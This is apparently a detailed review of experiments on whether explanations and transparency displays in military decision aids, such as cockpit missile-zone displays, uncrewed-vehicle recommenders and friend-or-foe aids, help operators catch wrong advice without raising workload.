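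*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes the plan for the program's last experiment, which was to involve whole teams of six. Eight teams would use the ordinary simulator, and eight others would use the new display after about five and a half hours of training in decision-making and teamwork. The plan added two measures that the earlier test lacked. Officers would rate their workload on NASA-TLX after each scenario, and an eye tracker would record how long the tactical action officer looked at each part of the display. But combining the display with training made the effect of the explanations alone even harder to isolate. Five teams had used the display without the training in 1998, but only as a pilot to refine the procedure.

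### Explaining the reach of a missile

British researchers' cockpit displays showed why an enemy aircraft was dangerous, without advising the pilot which enemy to worry about or what to do. They combined data from several sensors into a description of where the enemy's missiles could hit. A missile's reach depends on the speed, height and heading of both aircraft, so it is hard for a pilot to work out from the raw readings alone. The region from which a shot would succeed is called the launch success zone.

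*Explanatory tool for decision support on data-fused panoramic cockpit displays* (Coxell, Shorter and colleagues, 1995) compared four versions of the tool. The plain version gave each threat's type, speed and direction. The others added information about missile reach as text, graphics or both. Royal Air Force aircrew helped devise realistic scenarios. In the first experiment, participants had to pick out the most dangerous of three hostile aircraft. In the second, they had to decide whether an explanation for a single aircraft was correct.

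The second task is unusual and valuable because it tests whether people can tell a wrong explanation from a right one. If they can't, the explanation cannot help them catch the system's mistakes. Participants could not identify the erroneous explanations when these were presented as text, and Coxell and colleagues conclude that the text lacked transparency. A likely reason is that readers have little to compare a sentence about missile reach with, whereas they can check whether a zone drawn on a map fits the positions of the aircraft around it.

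Trust also affected the first task, where participants in a low-trust condition made fewer correct decisions than those in a high-trust condition and felt less aware of the situation. Their decisions suffered most when they had only text. This fits the failure to spot errors, because distrustful people will reject even a correct explanation if they cannot check it. Being able to check it reduces the need to trust its source. The finding is three decades old, but it applies equally to the fluent written explanations that language models now produce.

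People who received the explanations also remembered the hostile aircraft less well than people with the plain display. It is unclear how much this matters. The explanations may have taken attention away from the aircraft, or people may have had no reason to memorise readings that the display had already interpreted for them. In the second case, the poorer memory would do harm only if the display failed or the pilot had to look away.

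Bunting, Selcon and colleagues (1997), in *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat*, tested the idea by having military pilots fight one another in a simulator at distances too great for them to see the opposing aircraft. One version of the display showed the launch success zones of both aircraft, another showed only the enemy's, and a control version showed neither.

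Pilots attacked best and understood the situation best when the screen showed both zones, but they evaded best when it showed only the enemy's. Perhaps a pilot who can see that a shot is nearly possible is tempted to keep pursuing it, while one without that information would turn away. The result is a strong argument against designers simply maximising transparency, because the right amount depended on whether the pilot was attacking or evading.

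A simulated duel between pilots is closer to real combat than a series of questions about still displays, because the opponent is also a trained pilot who reacts. But the two pilots' results are not independent, since when one evades successfully, the other's attack has failed. Twenty pilots in ten duels would therefore provide less evidence than twenty pilots tested separately.

Stedmon and Selcon also examined how much of the zone a pilot needs to see, testing simpler versions alongside the full one developed at Farnborough. Some showed the zone along only one or two axes, and another reduced it to a circle. The researchers measured response times, errors, memory and self-rated awareness. The simpler versions did well enough for them to suggest that such versions might be useful in moving displays. If so, a pilot could get much of the benefit from a shape that takes up less of the screen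 and is quicker to read.

The British displays gave no advice, so they do not fit neatly into the comparison of advice alone with advice plus explanation. Pilots therefore could not do better just by following a recommendation. But the plain display lacked any information about missile reach, so the comparison tests whether pilots benefit from knowing something important about the enemy, and it would be surprising if they did not.

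Combining data for pilots does not always help them. In *Information Fusion for Situation Awareness in the Cockpit*, Waldron, Duggan and colleagues put six pilots with at least ten years' experience in a simulated future jet. The pilots flew towards a fixed location and estimated its position during the flight and again five minutes after it. A touchscreen showed the information separately, in combined form, or in a combined form called "drill-down", a term that usually means the user can open up the underlying data. The researchers found that combining the information could, on its own, make performance worse. Six pilots is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a display can process so much of the information that the pilot loses track of the data it is based on.

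### Fighter pilots with a classification aid

An experiment with fighter pilots in 2014 came closer to the comparison missing from the TADMUS and British work. The pilots classified objects using three displays. The first gave information about the object as text, with no automated help. The second added a suggested class from an automated aid. The third kept both and added a graph of the sensor values behind the suggestion alongside uncertain historical values, so pilots could see how well the current readings agreed with past ones.

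The pilots classified the most objects correctly with the third display and trusted it most, but they reported slightly more workload with it. Their confidence in their decisions was the same with all three displays.

Both displays with a suggestion took longer to use than the text alone, although people usually expect automation to save time. The suggestion slowed the pilots down even without an explanation, so the explanation cannot account for all of the extra time. The pilots may have worked out their own answer and then compared it with the aid's, as a careful pilot should with an unfamiliar aid.

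The aid gave a suggestion in both the second and third displays, so the comparison between them is the important one. Pilots were more accurate with the third, which is some of the better evidence in this area that explanation can help professionals. But the graph contained historical sensor values that the other displays did not, so pilots could have used it to classify the object themselves without thinking about the suggestion. A stricter test would have included a display with the graph and no suggestion. If pilots did equally well with that display, the benefit came from the extra data.

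The pilots' higher trust in the fullest display does not show that their trust was better calibrated, because their questionnaire ratings could have risen whether or not they had become better at catching errors.

Tove Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, brings together work of this kind from several domains. It concludes that transparency can improve operators' performance and trust calibration, but may also increase workload and slow decisions. For a fighter pilot, a few extra seconds may be acceptable for a correct classification at long range but far too long once the other aircraft can fire.

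Pilots made slower decisions with the classification aid in the experiment, but most thought that, after longer training, such an aid would help them make better decisions with more confidence and in less time. They could be right, since people read a familiar graph faster than a new one, but the experiment did not test the effect of longer training.

Swedish work on the question has continued with a project described in *Self-Explanatory Automation for Fighter Aircraft*, from the national innovation agency Vinnova. The aircraft maker Saab coordinated the project from July 2023 to August 2024, with one million kronor from Vinnova. The project produced a description of a prototype interface between pilots and the automation, and a plan for trials.

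### Army aviators and automation that explains itself

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable result from an experiment with 24 qualified US Army aviators at the Army's aeromedical laboratory. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer. A program estimated their workload, and automation could take over a task when the load became too high. In some sessions the display showed what the automation was doing and why, and in others it hid this. The researchers also varied whether the automation needed the aviator's agreement before taking over. Every aviator worked under all four combinations.

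Transparency substantially increased the aviators' workload (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected it to reduce workload. The aviators also multitasked less efficiently and were worse at monitoring the system. They understood the current situation better, and were better at anticipating what would happen next, when the display hid the automation's reasons (p = 0.005).

Transparency did not reliably raise trust either (p = 0.098). Trust depended mainly on whether the handover was voluntary. When the aviators could choose whether to hand over a task, they relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking on the task afterwards. The best combination was a voluntary handover with the reasons hidden, and the worst was a forced handover with the reasons shown. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the reasons by default and showing them on demand or in selected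 phases of a flight.

This result counts against the assumption that more transparency is better, and it comes from a larger sample of working aviators than most such experiments recruit. It conflicts with the fighter-pilot experiment less directly than it may seem to. The fighter pilots' graph contained sensor readings that helped them answer the question in front of them. The Army display explained why a program was taking over a task, which did not help the aviators with the tasks they still had to do and gave them more to read when the program had already classified them as busy.

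The TADMUS results fit the same pattern, since the officers gained most from panels that supplied a fact they needed. A reasonable hypothesis is that explanations are worth a busy professional's time when they bear on the decision itself, but usually not when they describe how the automation works. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of explanation with the same crews. The Army task was also a general test of multitasking, without targets or wrong advice, so it could not show whether transparency would have helped the aviators catch a mistake. That possible benefit is the main reason to accept the extra workload.

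### What a small group of experts can reveal

Experienced commanders and fighter pilots are scarce and busy, so researchers can recruit only a handful of them. To compensate, researchers test each person or team under every condition, which keeps differences in skill between people from hiding the effect of a display.

If eight teams each work with and without an aid, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the average improvement is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across teams, which is a very large effect. With 24 people, as in the Army experiment, the required ratio falls to about 0.6. A trial with eight teams that finds no difference, as with the warnings in the TADMUS test, may therefore have missed a useful improvement.

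Small trials are even less informative about rare disasters, which the Navy most wanted to prevent after the Vincennes. The eight TADMUS teams completed 16 runs with the new display. If none of those runs had ended in an attack on a friendly or neutral aircraft, the true rate of such attacks could still have been as high as 17% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that a panel of evidence reduces a rare error, researchers would need either hundreds of runs or scenarios that make the error much more common than it is at sea.

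The same difficulty affects overreliance. In a hypothetical experiment, 12 pilots each receive five wrong suggestions with an explanation and five without. They accept 36 of the 60 wrong suggestions without the explanation and 27 of the 60 with it. That is a reduction of a quarter, large enough to matter in practice, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the explanation had no effect. This calculation also treats every response as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Giving the pilots more wrong suggestions would make the estimate more precise, but they would soon notice that the aid was unreliable and treat it differently.

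Experts can show better than anyone else how a display fits into their work. Naval commanders disliked a panel designed around their own way of thinking, which even a large study of students could not have shown, because students do not think that way. Students also would not have known enough to ask for the changes that the TADMUS officers wanted, such as the power to overrule the system's threat assessments. These findings do not depend on a significance test, and eight teams are often enough to produce them.

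Results from experts may also understate how much a display could help less experienced officers. Morrison and colleagues suggest this to explain why the teams' conversations concentrated on the critical contacts with or without the display. Officers with long experience already knew where to look. A newly qualified officer might gain more from the same evidence panel, but might also be less able to notice a wrong entry.

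## Simulated missions supervising uncrewed vehicles and tracking ships

Because pilots and naval officers are scarce, researchers can instead train students or laboratory staff on a simpler task. In the usual design, each participant completes a series of short simulated missions. A scripted decision aid, which this literature usually calls an agent, recommends a plan for uncrewed vehicles or an identity for a ship, and the participant accepts or rejects the advice. The aid is wrong on a quarter to a third of the missions, and the experimenters vary how much of its reasoning the display shows.

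The main advantage of this design is that it produces many mistakes to study. The 131 Australian students who used the Recommender to choose between two uncrewed vehicles received a total of 6,550 wrong recommendations, whereas a trial with a dozen fighter pilots might yield a hundred. But the participants have an hour or two of training at most, and very little to lose if they make a mistake.

### Three levels of transparency

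Many of these displays follow the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. They adapted it from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the things around them, understands what they mean, and then predicts what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence laboratory, sets out what an operator should see at each of these three levels.

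Level 1 covers the aid's current state, its goal and the action it proposes, such as rerouting a convoy. Level 2 covers the reasons, which can include trade-offs and constraints such as dense fog on the current route. Level 3 covers the expected outcome, the plan's likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the prediction. A Level 3 message might give the expected delay from the detour and warn that the fog could spread.

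The model lists what designers could show but does not predict which level will help with which kind of mistake. Chen and colleagues did not think every display needs all three levels. They suggested that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. This would be useful to know for an air-defence officer, but Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested it. The usual experiment cannot test it because it adds the levels in order. If people do better at Level 3, the predictions may have helped by themselves or only together with the reasons.

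Laboratories also define the levels differently. Bhaskara reviewed five studies, all of which added the aid's reasoning at the second level. At the third level, some researchers added predicted outcomes, others added a statement of uncertainty, and one team added the age of the information, which is not a prediction. Comparing "high transparency" in one experiment with "high transparency" in another is therefore risky.

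### More of the good advice accepted

The Recommender experiment compared Level 1 with all three levels together. Tatasciore and colleagues gave each student 100 missions with each display, and the advice was correct in 75 of each 100.

| Measure | Sparser display | Fuller display | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | No reliable difference |
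| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| Response bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
| Time for correct decisions | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 0.09 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.05 |

The first row comes from the paper's detailed results, because its summary table swaps the two acceptance rates. Partial η² is the share of the variation that the display accounts for after the analysis removes other sources of variation. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 a large one. These figures make the display's effect look somewhat larger, because every student used both versions and the analysis could remove the differences between students. The gain in d′ is modest, at about a third of the standard deviation between students.

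The students were better at telling right advice from wrong with the fuller display. In 100 missions, they would get about 86 or 87 right with it, compared with 82 or 83 with the sparser one. Nearly all of this gain came from accepting more of the Recommender's correct advice. Overreliance barely changed, and the students still followed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations even when they could see the reasons for them.

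Students could find the Recommender's mistakes by comparing the charts with the map, but they then had to work out whether a mistake mattered. In a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the charts also contained a mistake too small to change the answer.

The pattern was much the same in an experiment on identifying ships. For *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, Chan (2017) recruited 27 staff of the Australian defence laboratory, aged 21 to 56. They classified vessels as friendly, neutral or suspect using a simulated ship's radar, the identity signals that vessels broadcast, and advice from an aid that used sensors aboard an uncrewed aircraft. The aid was right 70% of the time. Participants had no stated time limit, but Chan told them to be as quick and accurate as possible.

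The simplest display used coloured markers to rate the vessel's appearance, its speed and course, and its electronic signals. Green meant no threat, red a possible threat, and yellow no information. The second display added text giving the reasons, and the third also added text with predictions. Participants accepted 84% of the right advice with colours alone, 94% with reasons, and 98% with reasons and predictions. They rejected 83%, 76% and 81% of the wrong advice, respectively, and these differences were not significant. Sensitivity, which measures how well participants told right advice from wrong, rose from 1.99 to 2.66. The response criterion, c, fell from about zero to −0.34, which means participants became more inclined to accept advice.

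Each participant saw only six wrong recommendations per display, so Chan could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points in either direction. The evidence for the gain when recommendations were right is much stronger.

The source of the aid's mistakes probably matters more. Chan made the aid wrong by withholding the ship's own radar and the broadcast identity signals from it. In a hypothetical case, the aircraft's camera picks up what looks like a fishing boat, and the aid labels it neutral and explains why, but the vessel's broadcast signal lists it as a tanker. The explanation accurately describes the aid's reasoning but doesn't reveal the problem. The participant has to find the contradiction elsewhere on the screen and then decide that it outweighs a sensible-looking explanation. Chan suggests that people may want a stronger argument before they reject advice that comes with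 reasons.

### Reasons that exposed mistakes

In other experiments, explanations helped people catch bad advice. Bhaskara describes one by Mercado and colleagues, published in 2015 and 2016, in which participants directed uncrewed vehicles and chose between an aid's recommended plan and its second choice. Participants rejected 55% of the wrong recommendations when they saw only the plans, 67% when they also saw the reasons, and 81% when they saw the reasons and a statement of what was uncertain. With the extra information, they took no longer to decide and reported no more workload.

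The US Army's experiments with RoboLeader, software that manages a team of robots for a human supervisor, produced an even larger effect and then a reversal. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 students and local residents in Florida supervise a convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot while watching camera feeds for threats and dealing with messages that arrived about every 30 seconds. In each of three half-hour missions, RoboLeader proposed six detours, two of which were mistakes.

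The participants had enough information to catch those mistakes. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, and a simulated commander reported whether each was real or had cleared. One group of 20 got only RoboLeader's recommendation and accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong detours. A second group also got a short reason, such as a suspected roadside bomb, and accepted 1.14. The third group got the reason plus the number of hours since the hazard was reported, and accepted 2.65.

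| Experiment | What the display showed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Importance of each factor | 86% | 28% |
| | Plus reasons and expected results | 91% | 27% |
| Chan | Coloured markers | 84% | 14% |
| | Plus reasons | 94% | 22% |
| | Plus predictions | 98% | 15% |
| Mercado and colleagues | Plans only | 76% | 45% |
| | Plus reasons | 87% | 33% |
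| | Plus uncertainty | 89% | 19% |
| Wright and colleagues | Recommendation only | 93% | 54% |
| | Plus reason | 91% | 19% |
| | Plus age of report | 94% | 44% |

Explanations reduced overreliance in the two experiments where it was high without them. RoboLeader's supervisors accepted wrong detours about half the time when they saw only the recommendation. Chan's participants, by contrast, already rejected most of the bad advice when they had only coloured markers to guide them.

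The content of the explanations offers another reason for the difference. RoboLeader's short reason identified the hazard behind its recommendation. The hazard was already on the map, so this added no new facts, but a supervisor who remembered the commander's message about that hazard could see at once that the advice was out of date. Chan's explanations directed attention to the aircraft's sensors, which were the wrong thing to check.

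This refines the idea, suggested by the air-defence and cockpit experiments, that explanations help when they supply a fact the operator needs. They may also help by directing the operator to a fact already available, as long as the aid's mistake concerns that fact.

### When more information did harm

Information overload is unlikely to explain the third group's result in the RoboLeader study, although Wright and colleagues had predicted that a fuller explanation would overload people. The third group saw only a few extra characters at the end of a line, giving the age of the report. On the workload questionnaire, this group reported less time pressure and less frustration than the group given the reason alone.

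Wright and colleagues' other explanation, ambiguity, is more convincing. They did not tell participants how to weigh the age of a report, so a supervisor who could not tell whether a four-hour-old fog warning still applied might well have left the decision to the software. If so, designers should worry less about the amount of information and more about whether the operator knows how to use each item. The evidence for harm comes from comparing two groups of 20 people (p = 0.016), and people within each group varied enormously, so the study needs repeating.

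Wright and colleagues ran a second experiment in which supervisors could see the hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader's messages explained how it had weighed each one. This time the reasons had little effect on overreliance. The extra, ambiguous information again seemed to make people more complacent, and they made faster but worse decisions. Individual differences, such as spatial ability, mattered more than in the first experiment.

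Bhaskara found a few similar cases. In one route-planning experiment, participants used more fuel when the display showed both reasons and predictions than when it showed only reasons. In another, participants understood a robot's behaviour best when they saw its reasons and predicted outcomes, but this advantage was no longer reliable when the display also included uncertainty. However, participants in Mercado and colleagues' study did best with the fullest display, which included uncertainty. We can conclude only that the fullest display is sometimes the wrong choice.

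In a US Army aeromedical experiment with 24 aviators, workload ratings on NASA-TLX averaged about 61 out of 100 whether or not the display gave the automation's reasons, and neither pupil size nor heart rhythm differed reliably. These results cast serious doubt on Vogl and colleagues' conclusion that showing the reasons raised workload.

The workload finding depends on two performance scores, for multitasking efficiency and monitoring warning lights. In the published table of averages, both scores are better when the reasons are visible. Efficiency is 0.76 and 0.83 in the two conditions with reasons and 0.62 and 0.64 in the two without. The researchers had reversed the sign of these scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and they may have forgotten this when they interpreted the results.

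The same table contradicts their conclusion that aviators anticipated events better with the reasons hidden, since anticipation scores were 0.72 and 0.54 with reasons and 0.21 and 0.36 without. Hiding the reasons seems to have helped the aviators understand the current situation, though mainly when the automation took over without asking. Unless the table contains an error, the experiment gives no good reason to think that transparency burdens pilots, and the recommendation to hide the reasons by default has little support.

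The advantage of voluntary handovers remains after this check. Aviators scored 0.85 and 0.82 for understanding the situation when they chose whether to hand over a task, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 when the automation took it over without giving them a choice.

### Trust ratings

Trust scores would have been a poor way to choose the best RoboLeader display. The group that saw only the reason made the fewest mistakes but reported the least trust, at 54 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group that also saw the age of the report had the highest trust, at 62, and accepted more than twice as many wrong detours. The supervisors who rejected the most bad advice had presumably noticed how often the software was wrong.

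Trust rose slightly with transparency in the other two experiments. In Chan's experiment, participants' confidence in the aid's ability to analyse information rose from 4.8 to 5.2 out of 7, but their trust in its decisions did not reliably change. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, trust rose by 0.2 on a five-point scale. Participants in both experiments also became more willing to agree with the aid. The trust ratings seem to reflect this willingness more than the ability to spot the aid's mistakes.

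### Stated confidence

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether the Recommender's confidence labels helped. Of the 131 students, 67 saw the labels. Highly confident advice was right on 45 of 50 missions, and somewhat confident advice on 30 of 50.

The labels made no overall difference. Sensitivity was 1.98 with them and 1.99 without, and they had no reliable effect on speed, workload or trust. They also didn't make the fuller display more useful, although the researchers had thought a low-confidence label might prompt students to study the charts.

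The confidence labels changed how willing the students were to agree with the Recommender. When the label was "highly confident", they accepted more of the right advice (91%, against 87% for "somewhat confident") but rejected less of the wrong advice (64% against 74%). They also decided nearly two seconds faster. The changes in agreement cancelled out over a whole block of missions.

The labels had little room to improve students' accuracy. Based on the published rates, students got about 88% of the high-confidence missions right, but would have scored 90% by accepting all of the advice unchecked. They spent ten seconds per mission on checks that did not improve their accuracy. Checking did help on the other missions, where they got about 82% right and would have scored only 60% by always agreeing.

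Accurate labels could therefore have saved these students a lot of time, but the students had no other task to use it for, whereas an officer tracking twenty aircraft would. Tatasciore and colleagues similarly note that graded warnings helped in earlier experiments where participants had a second task.

The benefit also depends on how often the low-confidence advice is wrong. In a 2006 experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues discuss, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an aid for handling aircraft icing. Its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it, and some reported doing so. The Recommender's low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, so it was still worth following for anyone who could not work out the answer.

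Mercado and colleagues' statement of uncertainty helped more than the Recommender's labels, possibly because it was more specific. A participant might read that nobody knew how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, which identifies a weak point in the plan. A participant who reads "somewhat confident" has a reason to be careful but doesn't know where to look. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways, but it would be easy to test by giving the same aid both kinds of message.

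### The pooled evidence

According to Tatasciore and colleagues, reviews of this research, including the meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) and the systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), indicate that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

An average like this can hide overreliance, because accuracy also rises when people accept more of the right advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two earlier experiments from their group, as in the Recommender study, most of the benefit came when the advice was right. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which transparency led participants to reject less of the wrong advice and reduced their sensitivity.

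In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block how reliable the aid would be. The fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable. People overrelied more on the highly reliable aid, and the fuller display did not prevent this. People apparently study the reasons when they expect to find a mistake, so explanations may offer the least protection with the most reliable aids, whose mistakes are rare and unexpected.

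Experiments with experts are somewhat reassuring. Tatasciore and colleagues list some on nuclear power plants, ship navigation and the movement of soldiers on the ground, and say that experts generally performed better with more transparency. But the experts were often supervising a system and stepping in if necessary, which is a different job from accepting or rejecting one recommendation after another. Tatasciore and colleagues also advise care in ship navigation, where decisions can be urgent.

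### Why some displays save time

None of the experiments described in detail here put people under severe time pressure. Students with the Recommender used about 11 of their 25 seconds on average. Chan's experiment had no stated time limit. RoboLeader's supervisors had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, after which the simulation paused until they decided. Three of the people recruited for the first RoboLeader experiment fell asleep. In a separate experiment published in 2024, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether transparency can offset the effects of time pressure. It is one of the two earlier experiments in which most of the benefit came when the advice was right.

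The effects on speed differed even without much pressure. People made correct decisions about a second faster with the Recommender's fuller display. Chan's explanations made no reliable difference to how quickly people accepted correct advice, but with them people took about 33 seconds to reject wrong advice, instead of 26. Fighter pilots had been slower with a classification aid than without one, and so had Zelnio and Fendley's image analysts with theirs.

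The difference may depend on whether the display makes part of the comparison for the operator. In an invented mission, vehicle 1 would reach the search area in 12 minutes and vehicle 2 in 14, but rain on the first route adds four minutes. With the sparser display, a student has to read both times, find the rain symbol on the map, add the four minutes and compare 16 with 14, then do the same for fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller display includes the delay in its bars, which show 16 and 14 minutes, and puts a green border around the better one.

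If the Recommender doesn't account for the rain, the bars show 12 and 14, and the green border is around the wrong vehicle. Students who rely on the bars quickly get the wrong answer, while those who check them against the map will notice that the rain symbol is missing but have to redo the work the display was supposed to save. On this account, the time saved and the persistent overreliance have the same cause.

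The results fit reasonably well. Students were faster with the fuller display but no better at rejecting wrong advice. Chan's text described the aid's reasoning, but participants still had to compare that reasoning with the ship's radar and the broadcast signals, and the text saved them no time. An image analyst given a reference picture likewise has to compare it with the radar image. The fighter pilots' graph gave them more values to compare.

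Other explanations are possible, however. The students completed 100 missions with each display and learned the right answer after every one, while Chan's participants classified 22 vessels per display without feedback, so the students may have had enough practice to read the charts quickly. Charts may also be quicker to read than text, whatever they contain. An earlier experiment by Tatasciore and others on managing uncrewed vehicles found no effect of transparency on decision time, which counts against the idea that finished sums reliably save time.

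A direct test would keep the task, the advice and the mistakes the same and vary only how much of the calculation the display does for the operator. One group would see a list of the factors the software used, and another would see the finished scores. If the explanation saves time by reducing the operator's calculations, the group with the scores should be faster, and the group with the list should be better at noticing that the software left out rain.

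## Friend-or-foe identification trials

A soldier deciding whether an approaching figure is an enemy has to keep watching the figure, whereas the students who supervised uncrewed vehicles could look at a chart. An explanation for the soldier must therefore be readable at a glance or be given before the encounter. Some experimenters have put small displays next to the target. Others have briefed people on how an aid goes wrong, or taught them a rule that needs no software.

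### Telling people why an aid errs

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students at Cameron University in Oklahoma to use a decision aid to judge whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army base, contained a camouflaged soldier. At first, the students thought the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err. This explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

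The explanation changed how much students relied on the aid, but not always towards the right level. It helped students who had been ignoring a good aid and harmed those who had a poor one. A general account of why an aid fails makes each error seem more forgivable, but does much less to help students identify which answers are wrong.

### How much reliance is right?

To judge whether people rely on an aid too much or too little, an experimenter needs to know how much they should rely on it. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Canada's defence laboratory found a way to calculate this. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises their three experiments on a simulated aid for riflemen. In the real device, a unit on the rifle sends a laser query to a transponder on the target's helmet. A reply identifies a friend, but a missing reply does not prove that the target is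 an enemy. The same is true of an unlit lamp on Bryant and Smith's simulated device.

The hard decision is what to do about silence. Suppose that a share p of the silent targets are enemies and the rest are friends, and that shooting a friend counts as no worse than sparing an enemy. Signal detection theory then gives the response bias that produces the fewest mistakes:

c* = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

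Here d′ is the shooter's sensitivity by eye alone, and a negative c means a tendency to shoot. For an invented shooter with a d′ of 1.5, the formula gives these values:

| Share of silent targets that are enemies | Best response bias, c* | Enemies shot | Friends shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 67% | −0.46 | 89% | 39% |
| 80% | −0.92 | 95% | 57% |

If 80% of the silent targets are enemies, a shooter who keeps c at zero underuses the aid, and one who lowers c to −0.5 still underuses it, though by less.

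The last column shows a problem with the benchmark, which counts both kinds of mistake equally. Among 100 silent targets, 80 of them enemies, the best bias leads to about 15 mistakes, 11 of which are friends shot. A c of zero leads to 23 mistakes, but only 5 are friends shot. If shooting a friend counts as four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best c is zero. "Appropriate reliance" on such an aid therefore depends on how the experimenter scores the two mistakes, and an army might well score them differently.

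In the first Toronto experiment, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) varied the aid's reliability for 24 participants and told half of them how reliable it was. The informed half adjusted their response bias more appropriately as reliability changed, while the others had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. This is better evidence for disclosing reliability than the Fort Sill result, because the benchmark makes it possible to distinguish more appropriate reliance from greater reliance. However, each group had only 12 participants, and the informed group's better adjustment does not show that it reached the optimum.

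The experiment also examined how beliefs about the aid related to reliance on it. Participants who thought the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. But belief and reliance did not correlate strongly, which Bryant takes as a sign that trust is the link between them. That may be right, but a sample of 24 people is too small to show it. If trust were the only link, and correlated at 0.6 with both belief and reliance, belief and reliance would correlate at only 0.36, below the roughly 0.40 needed for statistical significance in a sample of this size.

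A second experiment varied how the aid was activated and how it gave feedback. These variations changed how much participants trusted the aid, but generally not how much they relied on it, so a questionnaire alone would have overstated the effect of the device's design.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then tested displays that showed the aid's reliability during the task. One was a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. The researchers also varied whether this information was part of the identification signal or separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the signal included the reliability information, and the fading graphic increased their sensitivity.

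The gain in sensitivity is the more interesting result. A display that changes during the task can show people when to rely on the aid, as can the separate confidence figures that Setter and colleagues proposed for radar images. When the display is built into the signal, the shooter also doesn't have to read a separate gauge, which may be why the combined version worked better.

Briefings can also make people worse at telling friend from foe. In another experiment from the same project, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and had to identify the soldiers they met. Before some blocks of trials, they read that there was a general threat in the area. In those blocks, they reported more enemies and mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often, but they were not significantly better at recognising real enemies.

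Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes later work by Jamieson on automatic target detection, which does not depend on transponders. The aid helped people shoot better, especially when they knew how far to trust it. People who knew about the aid's bias also identified targets more in line with it. This is good if the bias suits the mission, but if an aid too often labels people as enemies, following its bias more closely means shooting more friends.

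The Canadian project was also meant to include a field test, but the researchers could not find an exercise that allowed enough experimental control. The exercise they considered most seriously was in Florida in 2008. Forward air controllers make many of the key identification decisions, but those at the exercise were helping to run it and so supplied no data.

### Marks in a soldier's view

US Army researchers have studied aids for augmented reality headsets, which draw computer graphics over the wearer's view of the world. Target-recognition software can use the headset to mark a person or vehicle, usually with a coloured box. Like the red rings on the radar images, the box suggests where to look but doesn't explain why.

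Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, analysed data from 40 male soldiers who guarded an entry point in virtual reality. On each trial, a uniformed figure walked towards the soldier from about 50 or 100 metres away, arriving after roughly 16 or 22 seconds. The soldier had to identify the figure as friend or enemy by its camouflage. To make this harder, the researchers blended the two camouflage patterns, in a 65/35 split on some figures and a 51/49 split on others. The soldiers also had to report a civilian who appeared at a nearby window.

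Every soldier did the task under three conditions: no marks, yellow boxes, and a soft yellow glow around the target. The simulated aid always marked the approaching figure. It also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians walking around the scene, so three or four false marks were usually in view.

Neither kind of mark reduced identification errors or helped the soldiers notice the figure sooner. They misidentified 7% of the figures in unmixed camouflage, 12% of those in the 65% blends, and half of those in the 51% blends, which is what guessing would produce. With the box, they let the figure come slightly closer before deciding, to an average of 25 metres rather than about 27.5 metres in the other two conditions. The glow was more frustrating than no marks (45 against 36 out of 100), and several soldiers said it made their eyes uncomfortable.

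The lack of benefit is unsurprising, because the figure could appear in only four places, so the soldiers hardly needed help finding it, and the marks did not show whether it was friend or foe. The researchers make both points. A better test of a location cue would use targets that are hard to find.

The false marks on civilians did no visible harm either, but this is weak evidence that such marks are harmless. The researchers told the soldiers to ignore marked civilians and never required them to decide whether to shoot one. The experiment also had no condition in which the aid marked only the right figure, so the false marks could have cancelled out a benefit from the correct ones.

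An earlier experiment tested the effect of wrong marks directly. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of grassland scenes, as quickly and accurately as they could but with no time limit. An aid marked the targets with tank icons that hovered over them. Its errors were tanks without icons for one group and houses with icons for the other. The aid's reliability varied from 25% to 100%.

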